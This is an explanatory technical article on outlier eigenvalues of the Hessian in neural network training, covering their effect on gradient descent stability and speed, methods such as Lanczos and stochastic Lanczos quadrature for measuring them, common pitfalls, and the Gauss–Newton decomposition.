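# Hessian eigenvalue outliers in neural network training and their effect on optimisation

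## What are the outlier eigenvalues of a training loss?

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along particular directions around the current weights. In many trained networks, nearly all of these eigenvalues are close to zero, while a few, often about as many as the classes the network must distinguish, are orders of magnitude larger. Researchers call the near-zero eigenvalues the bulk and the few large ones the outliers. Outliers matter to optimisation because plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to every direction, and a rate that suits the flat directions can be far too large for the sharply curved ones.

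### Loss, gradient and curvature

A network turns an input x into an output f(w, x) that depends on its weights w, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training uses N examples, each an input with its correct answer y. A function ℓ scores how far the output falls from the answer, and the training loss is the average score:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

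w ← w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate. Computing ∇L exactly requires a pass through all N examples for each step, so practitioners rarely do it. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample, the mini-batch. The estimate is correct on average but has a random error at each step.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss L at one point. The Hessian H describes how that slope changes as the weights move, and its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, so measuring its eigenvalues takes special methods.

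An eigenvector q of H is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, so Hq = λq, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Since H is symmetric, a network with n weights has n such directions, all at right angles to one another. Moving a short distance s along q changes the loss by about s(∇L·q) + ½λs². The loss therefore curves sharply upward along q when λ is large and positive, barely curves when λ is near zero, and curves downward when λ is negative. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, 1992) describes the geometry for a quadratic loss. The points of equal loss form an ellipsoid whose axes are the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the second derivatives along those axes. In three dimensions, one large eigenvalue and two small ones give an ellipsoid shaped like a pancake.

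By convention λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next, and so on down. Much of the literature calls λ₁ the sharpness.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

The effect of unequal curvatures is easiest to see on a loss that is exactly quadratic, with its minimum at w*:

L(w) = L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

The gradient is then H(w − w*). Putting it into the update rule and subtracting w* from both sides gives

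new error = (I − ηH) × old error

where the error is w − w* and I is the identity matrix. Let eᵢ be the part of the error that lies along the i-th eigenvector. H multiplies that part by λᵢ and does not mix it with the others, so after t steps

eᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ eᵢ(0)

The value of ηλᵢ determines how the error along direction i changes at each step. If it is below 1, the error shrinks steadily, and if it is exactly 1, the error vanishes in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the weights overshoot the minimum each time but land closer than before. Above 2, they land further away each time, so the error grows without limit. Gradient descent therefore converges in every direction only if λ₁ stays below 2/η, the stability limit. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990) worked through these regimes for neural networks in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*.

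Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the limit of 2/η with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of η = 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and both directions converge, with each step multiplying the error in the steep direction by −0.8. At η = 0.11, the limit falls to 18.2 and the multiplier becomes −1.2, so the weights oscillate more widely in the steep direction at each step, while the error in the flat direction continues to shrink.

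Now suppose the eigenvalues are 1000 and 1. The steep direction requires η to be below 2/1000 = 0.002. In the flat direction, the error is multiplied by 1 − η at each step, so each step removes at most 0.2% of the remaining error, and halving it takes about 350 steps. With a smaller η of 0.001, the steep direction converges in one step, but halving the error in the flat direction takes nearly 700. Without the steep direction, η could be 1 and the flat direction would converge in one step. Ten directions with an eigenvalue of 1000 would slow the flat direction no more than one does.

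The unequal curvatures slow training here, a problem numerical analysts call bad conditioning. If both eigenvalues were 1000, η = 0.001 would reach the minimum in one step. Le Cun and colleagues showed that with η set to 1/λ₁, the error in the slowest direction falls to roughly a third in a number of steps, called the time constant, equal to the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest non-zero one.

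Le Cun and colleagues also found an isolated eigenvalue of this harmful kind. They studied a single linear unit with N independent inputs, each with mean m and variance v. The Hessian of its squared-error loss is the covariance matrix of the inputs (without the means subtracted), and with unlimited data it has one eigenvalue of Nm² + v and N − 1 eigenvalues of v. For 100 inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the large eigenvalue is 301 times the others. Subtracting the mean from each input removes this outlier. They used this result to explain the empirical rule that networks learn faster with centred inputs, and the advantage of activation functions that are symmetric around zero.

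A deep network's training loss is not quadratic, but a quadratic function approximates it for short moves around any point. The curvature matrix of that approximation is the Hessian at the point. Cohen and colleagues note that gradient descent with learning rate η would diverge on this approximation wherever the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, exceeds 2/η, but may behave differently on the real loss.

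### The spectra of small trained networks

For a long time nobody knew what the spectrum, the full list of eigenvalues, looked like for a trained multi-layer network. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed it exactly by using small networks. One set of experiments used 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Another trained networks with 18 to 434 weights on points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian distributions, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

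On the two blobs, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. Making the network larger only added eigenvalues at and near zero. The pattern persisted when squared error replaced log-likelihood as the loss. Widening the blobs until they overlapped, which made the classes harder to separate, increased the top two eigenvalues well beyond the variation measured over 5,000 random starting points. The weights had about the same overall size in each case, so larger weights could not explain all of the growth.

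This led to a conjecture that Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) stated in full and tested in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. It holds that adding weights while keeping the data fixed only enlarges the bulk, and that changing the data while keeping the network fixed affects only the outliers. To test the effect of the data, they drew points from k Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, one cluster per class, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units for k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. In the plotted spectra, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap equalled k. To test the effect of network size, they trained four networks with 10 to 70 hidden units (7,960 to 55,660 weights) on the same 1,000 MNIST digits. The upper end of the spectrum kept its shape across all four. Some negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training, but they were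 orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

Later work supports the broad picture of a bulk and outliers. Vardan Papyan, in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), found both in full-size image classifiers on many datasets, with the number of outliers "arguably" equal to the number of classes. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, which deliberately borrows the 2016 paper's title, returned to the original settings and found the same bulk and outliers. The spectra also contain further clusters, some of them close to zero but distinctly positive, and the number of clusters does not depend on the number of classes. Outliers also appear in a regression task, which has no classes, and their number is of the order of the input dimension, so the rule of one outlier per class applies to classifiers rather than to networks in general.

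The claim that outliers depend only on the data has held up less well. Sagun and colleagues themselves saw an effect of the training algorithm, with batches of 512 examples leading to larger outliers than batches of 10 on identical data. Architecture also matters. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, on data with the same variance in every direction. They proved that, under specially balanced starting weights, the non-zero eigenvalues still split into two clusters, and the ratio between the clusters grows in proportion to the number of layers. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio was close to the number of layers. A split therefore doesn't require data with unequal variance across directions. But outliers in trained classifiers can be a thousand times larger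 than a typical bulk eigenvalue, a far bigger gap than the factor of seven in these simulations, so depth of this kind seems more like a contributor to the outliers than a rival explanation of them.

### Where does an outlier begin?

All of these researchers agree that outliers lie clearly above the bulk. They have no common rule for "clearly". The appendix of the 2017 paper shows how much hangs on the choice. Sagun and colleagues counted outliers by three rules: cut the sorted list at the largest difference between neighbours, cut it at the largest ratio between neighbours, or look for the elbow where the plotted curve bends. These are some of their counts, for networks with ReLU or tanh units:

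| Training run | Classes | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ReLU | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Gradient descent, ReLU | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| SGD, ReLU | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| SGD, ReLU | 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| SGD, ReLU | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| Gradient descent, tanh | 5 | 2 | 17 | no count |

The difference rule fails when the outliers vary widely in size. With eigenvalues of 1000, 300 and 50 above a bulk near 1, the largest drop comes right after the first, so the rule counts only one outlier. The ratio rule can fail among the smallest eigenvalues, because two tiny values can differ by a large factor. The elbow rule gives the count closest to the number of classes in most of the runs, but it also relies most on visual judgment. The number of outliers does closely match the number of classes in many of these runs, though the match depends partly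 on the choice of cutoff.

Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of matrices with random entries, offers a stricter test. Suppose the Hessian behaves like the covariance matrix of random vectors that have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is ℓ. If α is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, and α is at least 1, the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk only when ℓ exceeds 1 + √α. With 100 weights per example, ℓ must exceed 11. By this test, an outlier is an eigenvalue that sampling noise alone could not have produced. However, the theorem assumes independent inputs, and Sagun and colleagues knew of no extension to the correlated data that real networks train on.

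Many later papers skip the search for a gap and take the top K eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes. The space spanned by their eigenvectors is the dominant subspace. This is convenient, and it always yields K directions, whether or not anything separates them from the rest. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used a ratio instead:

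ζ = λ₁/λ_K

They reasoned that if a spectrum has K − 1 outliers, then λ_K already belongs to the bulk and ζ is much greater than 1. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves ζ unchanged, which helps when comparing networks whose weights differ in scale. But the measure depends on the assumed number of outliers being correct. For example, a ten-class network with ten eigenvalues at 1000 and the rest at 1 would have ζ = 1, the same as a network with no outliers.

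It is often doubtful whether the last eigenvalue counted as an outlier really is one. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) lists the top eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Eight, from 828.6 down to 20.5, are at least a thousand times the median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134. The ninth is close to zero, but the paper's method still treats its direction as one of the special ones. The bulk can also be hard to define. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan re-examined published spectra and noticed that some contain more than one bulk. Deng and colleagues note that other researchers describe the spectra as heavy-tailed, which would mean that the eigenvalues thin out gradually and any cutoff is partly arbitrary.

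A large λ₁ does not by itself identify an outlier. Multiplying the loss by 1000 multiplies every eigenvalue by 1000, but dividing the learning rate by 1000 then restores exactly the same training run. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly point out that a large λ₁ forces a low learning rate, but that this slows training only if the rest of the spectrum is much smaller.

### Slowness and instability

Outliers slow training on a noiseless quadratic because they raise the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Ghorbani and colleagues argued in 2019 that they slow training in real networks as well. Whether they do depends on factors the quadratic model leaves out, such as mini-batch noise and how much of the remaining loss lies in the flat directions.

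Whether outlier eigenvalues make training unstable depends on the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the learning rate, η, not on any ratio between eigenvalues. Gradient descent with η = 0.003 diverges on a quadratic loss whose eigenvalues are all 1000, even though that loss has no outliers. With eigenvalues of 1000 and 1 and η = 0.0001, gradient descent is stable but takes about 7,000 steps to halve the error in the flat direction, where the eigenvalue is 1.

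## How are outlier eigenvalues measured in large networks?

A large network's Hessian is too big to store, which rules out standard eigenvalue routines. With n weights, the Hessian has n² entries. At four bytes per entry, it would take up 400 terabytes for a network with ten million weights and about 200 exabytes for a language model with 7 billion. Standard routines also take a number of operations proportional to n³. The methods in use recover the outliers and the rough shape of the bulk from tens or hundreds of products of the Hessian with vectors, which they compute without forming the Hessian itself.

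### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction v. To compute it exactly, software first computes the gradient ∇L, then takes its dot product with v, which is a single number, and then differentiates that number with respect to the weights. Since v is constant, the result is

∇(∇L · v) = Hv

The gradient of L = w₁²w₂ is (2w₁w₂, w₁²). Its dot product with v = (1, 0) is 2w₁w₂. The gradient of that dot product is (2w₂, 2w₁), which is the first column of the Hessian, obtained without computing the second.

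Pearlmutter (1994) showed in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* that an exact Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. According to the software guide *Why HVP, not full H*, the product takes roughly one extra backward pass on top of the gradient in PyTorch. Memory grows with the number of parameters n, rather than with n² as storing the full Hessian would require. But each product uses the full training loss, so a measurement with 90 products requires 90 passes through all the training data.

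Models too large for one processor add a difficulty, because their weights lie scattered over many machines and the usual routines for Hv would have to gather them. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use two ordinary gradient computations instead:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε in 32-bit arithmetic lies between 0.001 and 0.01, with a typical error around 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 0.1 and the error about 10⁻².

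They then tried a range of values for ε on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Clear outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no distinct outliers. The method therefore failed at the top of the theoretically recommended range. When it finds no outliers, that is weak evidence that none exist unless the result holds across several step sizes.

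### Power iteration and the Lanczos method

The simplest way to find λ₁ is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of v along the i-th eigenvector by λᵢ, so v gradually turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. vᵀHv then approximates that eigenvalue.

Power iteration converges faster when the gap between λ₁ and the next eigenvalue is larger. If the top two eigenvalues are 1000 and 500, each Hessian-vector product halves the component along the second eigenvector relative to the component along the first. If they are 1000 and 990, each product reduces this ratio by only 1%. Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, which may be negative. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum of a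 freshly initialised ResNet-32, an image classifier with 32 layers, and disappear within the first 1% of training.

One can find several outliers by subtracting each eigenvector found and starting again, or by repeatedly multiplying a group of vectors by the Hessian while keeping them at right angles to one another. Papyan used the second method, subspace iteration, in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* to locate the top eigenvalues, one per class. Removing them from the matrix before estimating the bulk of the spectrum also gave a sharper picture of the bulk.

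Power iteration throws away every vector but the last. The Lanczos method keeps them and looks for the best approximation to an eigenvector among all combinations of v, Hv, H²v and so on. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, starting from q₁ = v. At each step it multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescales what remains. Because H is symmetric, in exact arithmetic only the last two vectors contribute anything to subtract:

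Hqⱼ = βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁ + αⱼqⱼ + βⱼqⱼ₊₁

The numbers α and β form a small m × m matrix T, with the αs on the diagonal, the βs directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. A standard routine quickly finds the eigenvalues of T, which are called Ritz values. As m grows, the extreme Ritz values rapidly approach the extreme eigenvalues of H.

How much quicker than power iteration? Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019), in *Deep Curvature Suite*, reproduce a textbook comparison of the factors that bound the remaining error in λ₁. A smaller factor means a tighter guarantee:

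| λ₁/λ₂ | Steps | Lanczos | Power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| 1.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1.01 | 20 | 0.0020 | 0.69 |

Granziol and colleagues show that m Lanczos steps do not generally return the top m eigenvalues, because the m Ritz values approximate the whole spectrum, including its middle and its negative end. They built a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with half its eigenvalues at zero, a broad bulk between 0 and 15, and a few further eigenvalues scattered between −10 and 60. Five Lanczos steps found the largest and smallest eigenvalues but missed outliers near 20 and 30. Thirty steps also reproduced the shape of the bulk. A short run therefore tends to undercount outliers. Running the method again on −H plus a constant, a common way to find the smallest eigenvalues, adds no information because the same products span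 the same space.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

An outlier is large relative to the bulk of the eigenvalues, so identifying one requires measuring the bulk as well. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectral density, the curve that gives the share of eigenvalues near each value.

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1. The squared overlaps (v·qᵢ)² with the eigenvectors of H add up to 1, and each is 1/n on average, so a random vector gives every eigenvalue the same expected weight.
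2. Run m Lanczos steps from v to get the small tridiagonal matrix T.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of T. The eigenvalues are the nodes. The weight of each node is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, which measures how much of v lies along the corresponding direction.
4. Replace each node with a narrow Gaussian bump whose area is the node's weight, and add the bumps.
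5. Repeat with k random vectors and average the curves.

Quadrature approximates an integral by a weighted sum over a few points. The m nodes and weights reproduce the average of every polynomial in λ up to degree 2m − 1, the highest degree that any m points can guarantee. These averages are weighted by the overlaps of v.

A matrix with three eigenvalues shows what this does to an outlier. Let H have 10, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and start from v = (1, 1, 1)/√3, which gives each eigenvalue a weight of one third. The first step gives α₁ = vᵀHv = 11/3 ≈ 3.67. Subtracting α₁v from Hv leaves (19, −8, −11)/(3√3), whose length is β₁ ≈ 4.50. Scaled to length 1, this is the second vector, and it gives α₂ = 3674/546 ≈ 6.73. So

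T ≈ [3.67  4.50; 4.50  6.73]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are about 9.95 and 0.45, with weights of about 0.34 and 0.66.

After two Lanczos steps, the estimate of the outlier at 10 is already accurate to within 1%, and its weight is close to the correct one third. The other node represents the bulk eigenvalues, 1 and 0, as a single point near their average, with roughly their combined weight. Power iteration with the same two matrix-vector products would estimate λ₁ at 9.91, which is slightly less accurate, and would give no information about the other eigenvalues. A third Lanczos step would recover all three eigenvalues exactly.

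*Make the most of what you have* (2025) distinguishes two approximations in this method. Random vectors replace the full average over all directions, and Lanczos steps replace the exact density for each vector. Refining the result requires more vectors and more steps. With k random vectors, the sampling error falls only as 1/√k, but in large networks it is tiny even with one vector, because that vector already averages over millions of eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues proved a bound in which the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(nk), where n is the number of weights. Granziol and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Two different random vectors gave 6.8885 and 6.8891 for the largest eigenvalue and −0.0455 and −0.0456 for the smallest.

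That agreement concerns the outliers' locations. Their weights are much less reliable because they depend on the squared overlap between a random vector and an eigenvector, which has a standard deviation √2 times its average. A tall outlier bump from a single random vector may therefore be one eigenvalue or three. Lanczos also returns only a single node for exactly equal eigenvalues. For counting outliers, subspace iteration is safer than reading heights off a density plot.

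### Validation and cost

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their implementation on a network small enough for an exact calculation. It had one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 weights, and they trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits. They used ten random vectors, 90 Lanczos steps and bumps of variance 10⁻⁵. The total area between the estimated and exact smoothed densities was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The estimate matched the exact curve in the bulk, roughly from −0.2 to 0.4, and among the outliers between 0.4 and 10.

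For a fixed random vector, 80 steps already reduced the error to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The remaining error must therefore have come almost entirely from using ten random vectors instead of all directions. This is a strong check of the method, but it only tested a smoothed density on a small network, and the range of outliers was modest by later standards.

An older approach approximates each narrow bump with a fixed polynomial, usually built from Chebyshev polynomials. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it with the same number of Hessian-vector products and the same bump width as Lanczos, and even supplied the exact averages it needs, but artefacts of the approximation hid almost all the detail. A fixed polynomial has to be close to zero over the whole range of eigenvalues except at one spike, and even a polynomial of degree 500 left a visible error. Lanczos instead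 places its nodes where the eigenvalues are. Papyan also found a polynomial method of this kind "temperamental and problematic".

This conclusion applies to plain Chebyshev approximation with narrow bumps. *Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) combines Chebyshev polynomials with a low-rank approximation of the matrix and tracks the density of the Hessian's eigenvalues during training. The network had only 6,782 weights, so the result does not yet show that the method is competitive at full scale.

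Ghorbani and colleagues ran 90 Lanczos steps in about an hour on ten Tesla P100 processors for a network trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, 90 steps took about 20 hours for ResNet-18 and three days for Inception V3, which has 27 million weights. For ResNet-18, processing one random vector took about half as long as training the model. Granziol and colleagues needed about 28 seconds per step for VGG-16 on a single consumer graphics card, or about 46 minutes for 100 steps.

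The number of Lanczos steps needed depends on how small an eigenvalue one wants to resolve relative to the largest, λ₁. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m². Ninety steps then reach eigenvalues about 8,000 times smaller than λ₁. The trained ResNet-50 of the previous section has a top eigenvalue of 828.6 and a median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134, so resolving the median would take about 250 steps. A Hessian with large negative eigenvalues needs more, since Lanczos must resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle. Granziol and Juarev had the compute for only ten steps on a language model with 120 billion weights. By this rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues only down to about λ₁/100, so such a run can estimate the extreme eigenvalues but gives very little information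 about the bulk.

Several packages now implement these methods. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) computes the top eigenvalues, the trace and the full eigenvalue density. *Deep Curvature Suite* also plots the loss along individual eigenvectors. The curvlinops library, presented in *Position* (2025), lets users multiply by a curvature matrix without handling its internals.

Shortcuts that need less computation can be badly misleading. For their artificial matrix with eigenvalues between −10 and 60, Granziol and colleagues found that all the diagonal entries lay between 3.3 and 5.3, so the diagonal shows no outliers. Treating each layer separately also introduces large errors. When Granziol and Juarev multiplied random vectors by the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-weight language model, ignoring the interactions between layers gave an average relative error of 94%. This test didn't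 measure the outliers directly, but the error is reason enough to distrust a λ₁ pieced together from single layers.

### What can go wrong

The Lanczos vectors are perpendicular in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding errors slowly bring back directions the method has already covered. An outlier's direction comes back fastest because each product multiplies any trace of it by a large eigenvalue. Eventually the method lists the same eigenvalue again as a new one. These duplicates, or "ghost" eigenvalues, are especially harmful in a study of outliers because one real outlier can be counted as two. They also push the true eigenvalues down the list. The supposed tenth eigenvalue may really be the seventh, which makes λ₁₀ too high and the outlier ratio ζ too low.

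Reorthogonalisation prevents ghosts, which are duplicate copies of eigenvalues, by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier vectors, not just the last two. This requires storing every vector. Papyan skipped reorthogonalisation, kept three vectors in memory instead of 90 or more, and ran the measurements on one processor. Ghosts appeared, but in tests on artificial matrices the estimated density was still accurate. Meterez and colleagues found that without reorthogonalisation the method lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision. To run 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million weights, they stored every vector, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 processors. These findings are compatible because ghosts distort a density curve less than a count of eigenvalues, and Papyan mostly ran 128 steps and located the outliers separately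 by subspace iteration.

Researchers disagree more about precision. Ghorbani and colleagues added up their products and reorthogonalised in double precision (64 bits). Meterez and colleagues saw no difference between 32 and 64 bits, but found that storing the vectors in a 16-bit format reduced accuracy. Granziol and Juarev found that bfloat16, also a 16-bit format, changed the spectrum only slightly, mainly by broadening some outliers. These studies used different number formats and had different aims. Meterez and colleagues were trying to measure eigenvalues a million times smaller than λ₁. For the outliers alone, 16-bit storage may well be enough if the arithmetic is done in 32 bits.

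Computing H on only part of the training data also saves computation. For language models, this seems to have little effect on the results. Meterez and colleagues compared 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with 100 million and found no significant difference, and Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change when they used 30 times as much data. These samples are still large, and a small mini-batch can overestimate the largest eigenvalue. On average, the largest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is at least as large as that of the full Hessian, because each batch's top eigenvector can fit the random variation in that batch. Averaging these eigenvalues over batches does not remove the bias.

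Every Hessian-vector product in a run must use the same Hessian. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and random cropping or flipping of images both change the loss from one product to the next, so Papyan removed them. Ghorbani and colleagues fixed every random seed and the order of the data, and locked the shared variables so that parallel workers could not overwrite each other's sums. They noted that without these steps, it is unclear which matrix the method is using.

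Batch normalisation makes outlier eigenvalues harder to measure. It rescales a network's activations by their mean and variance over the current mini-batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in its batch, and shuffling the data changes the Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues dealt with this by defining the training loss as an average over fixed batches. *Deep Curvature Suite* can also measure such a network in evaluation mode, where stored averages replace the batch statistics. This changes the loss as a function of the weights, and therefore the Hessian, so a plot that shows results for both Hessians should note the difference.

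### Which number to track?

A full density at every stage of training is expensive, and hard to compare between runs. Most studies therefore follow one or two numbers. Consider four imaginary ten-class networks with 1,000 weights each:

| Spectrum | λ₁ | ζ = λ₁/λ₁₀ | λ₂/λ₁ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nine eigenvalues of 100, the rest 0.1 | 100 | 1000 | 1 | 999 |
| B: one of 100, the rest 0.1 | 100 | 1000 | 0.001 | 200 |
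| C: ten of 100, the rest 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1099 |
| D: all 1, no outliers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1000 |

The sharpness λ₁ is the number to compare with the stability limit 2/η, and it takes the least computation to estimate accurately. It does not distinguish A, B and C or describe the flat directions. A lower λ₁ also does not guarantee easier training. When Yao and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue late in training was about 100 instead of 150, yet accuracy fell from 92% to 87%.

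The ratio ζ distinguishes A from D but not from B, and it does not detect C's ten outliers. Tracking λₖ/λ₁ for every k from 2 to 11 distinguishes all four spectra, because the sequence drops where the outliers end. But this requires more accurate eigenvalues, and ghost eigenvalues distort the sequence directly. Like any ratio, λₖ/λ₁ also gives no information about stability.

The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues and can be estimated without Lanczos steps. If the entries of v are random signs, +1 or −1, then vᵀHv equals the trace on average, so a few Hessian-vector products are enough. But A and D have nearly the same trace, one because of nine outliers and the other because of a thousand ordinary eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues can also cancel positive ones. In a ResNet-18 at the end of training on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues measured a total of 0.449 for the positive part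 of the density and 0.434 for the size of the negative part, and the trace would reflect only the small difference between them.

None of these numbers shows whether the outlier directions stay put. For that, one compares the dominant subspace at two moments. If the columns of U and U′ are the top k eigenvectors at the earlier and the later moment, the overlap is

‖UᵀU′‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two subspaces coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about k/n for two random subspaces. It is better than following single eigenvectors, because when two outliers swap places in the ranking, the first eigenvector appears to turn by 90 degrees though the subspace has not moved. Overlap ignores the size of the eigenvalues, and it depends on k. If k is one too many, the last vector comes from the bulk and may change at random, which can lower the overlap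 by up to 1/k for no interesting reason. The same choice of k affects gradient alignment, the share of the gradient's squared length inside this subspace.

Rescaling the loss rescales every eigenvalue, so fixed cutoffs are risky for any measure. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore measures negative curvature with a threshold proportional to the largest eigenvalue. A related problem occurs near zero. Granziol and colleagues found that 37% of VGG-16's spectral weight lay below zero, but almost all of that was on a single node at −0.0003. Without that node, the share was 0.05%.

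### The same function with a different sharpness

Even a perfectly measured λ₁ is a property of the weights and not of the function the network computes. Take a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

f(x) = a · max(0, bx)

Doubling b and halving a leaves f unchanged for every input. When b is positive, the training loss on the single example x = 1, y = 1 is ½(ab − 1)². Any weights with ab = 1 fit the example perfectly, and the Hessian at those weights has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, though the two networks give identical outputs.

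Batch normalisation creates a similar freedom for the weights as a whole. If it follows every layer, multiplying all the weights by c does not change the output. The gradient then shrinks by a factor of c and the Hessian by c², so weights ten times as large have a sharpness 100 times smaller. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this does not make the problem any easier. A learning rate c² times as large would produce the same training run on the larger weights. The outlier ratio ζ stays the same.

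Rescaling only part of a network can change the ratio of its Hessian eigenvalues without changing the function it computes. For example, two ReLU units, each fitting its own output, have a summed loss of ½(a₁b₁ − 1)² + ½(a₂b₂ − 1)². When all four weights are 1, the two non-zero eigenvalues are both 2, so their ratio is 1. Changing the first pair of weights to 10 and 0.1 makes the eigenvalues 100.01 and 2, which raises the ratio to about 50.

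This dependence on the choice of weights is a serious objection to claims about the function, such as how well it will do on new data. It matters less for optimisation, because gradient descent works on the weights and is affected by the larger curvature. Under the quadratic approximation, gradient descent is stable at a = b = 1 for any learning rate below 1, but at a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is stable only for rates below about 0.02.

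## Where do the outliers come from?

In trained classifiers, the outliers come mostly from how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Examples of the same class produce similar responses, so their contributions to the curvature add up along a few shared directions, roughly one per class. Vardan Papyan developed this explanation between 2018 and 2020, and it is the one best supported by measurements. It does not explain why the responses become so large. Two other explanations address that, one based on small groups of conflicting examples and the other on network depth.

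### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the remainder

The weights affect the loss in two stages: they determine the outputs f, and the outputs determine the score ℓ. Differentiating twice with the chain rule therefore gives two terms:

H = G + R

G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ

R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c(w, xᵢ)

Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the K outputs on example i with respect to the weights, and Aᵢ is the K × K matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the Hessian the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. The remainder R contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, each multiplied by the first derivative of ℓ with respect to that output, so it vanishes when the network fits every example exactly.

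Take a network with two weights and output f = ab, and a single example with loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = 2 and b = 1,

G = [1 2; 2 4], R = [0 1; 1 0], H = [1 3; 3 4]

G has eigenvalues 5 and 0, R has 1 and −1, and H has about 5.85 and −0.85. The large eigenvalue comes mostly from G, and the negative one exists only because of R. More generally, G has no negative eigenvalues with squared error or cross-entropy, so any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from R.

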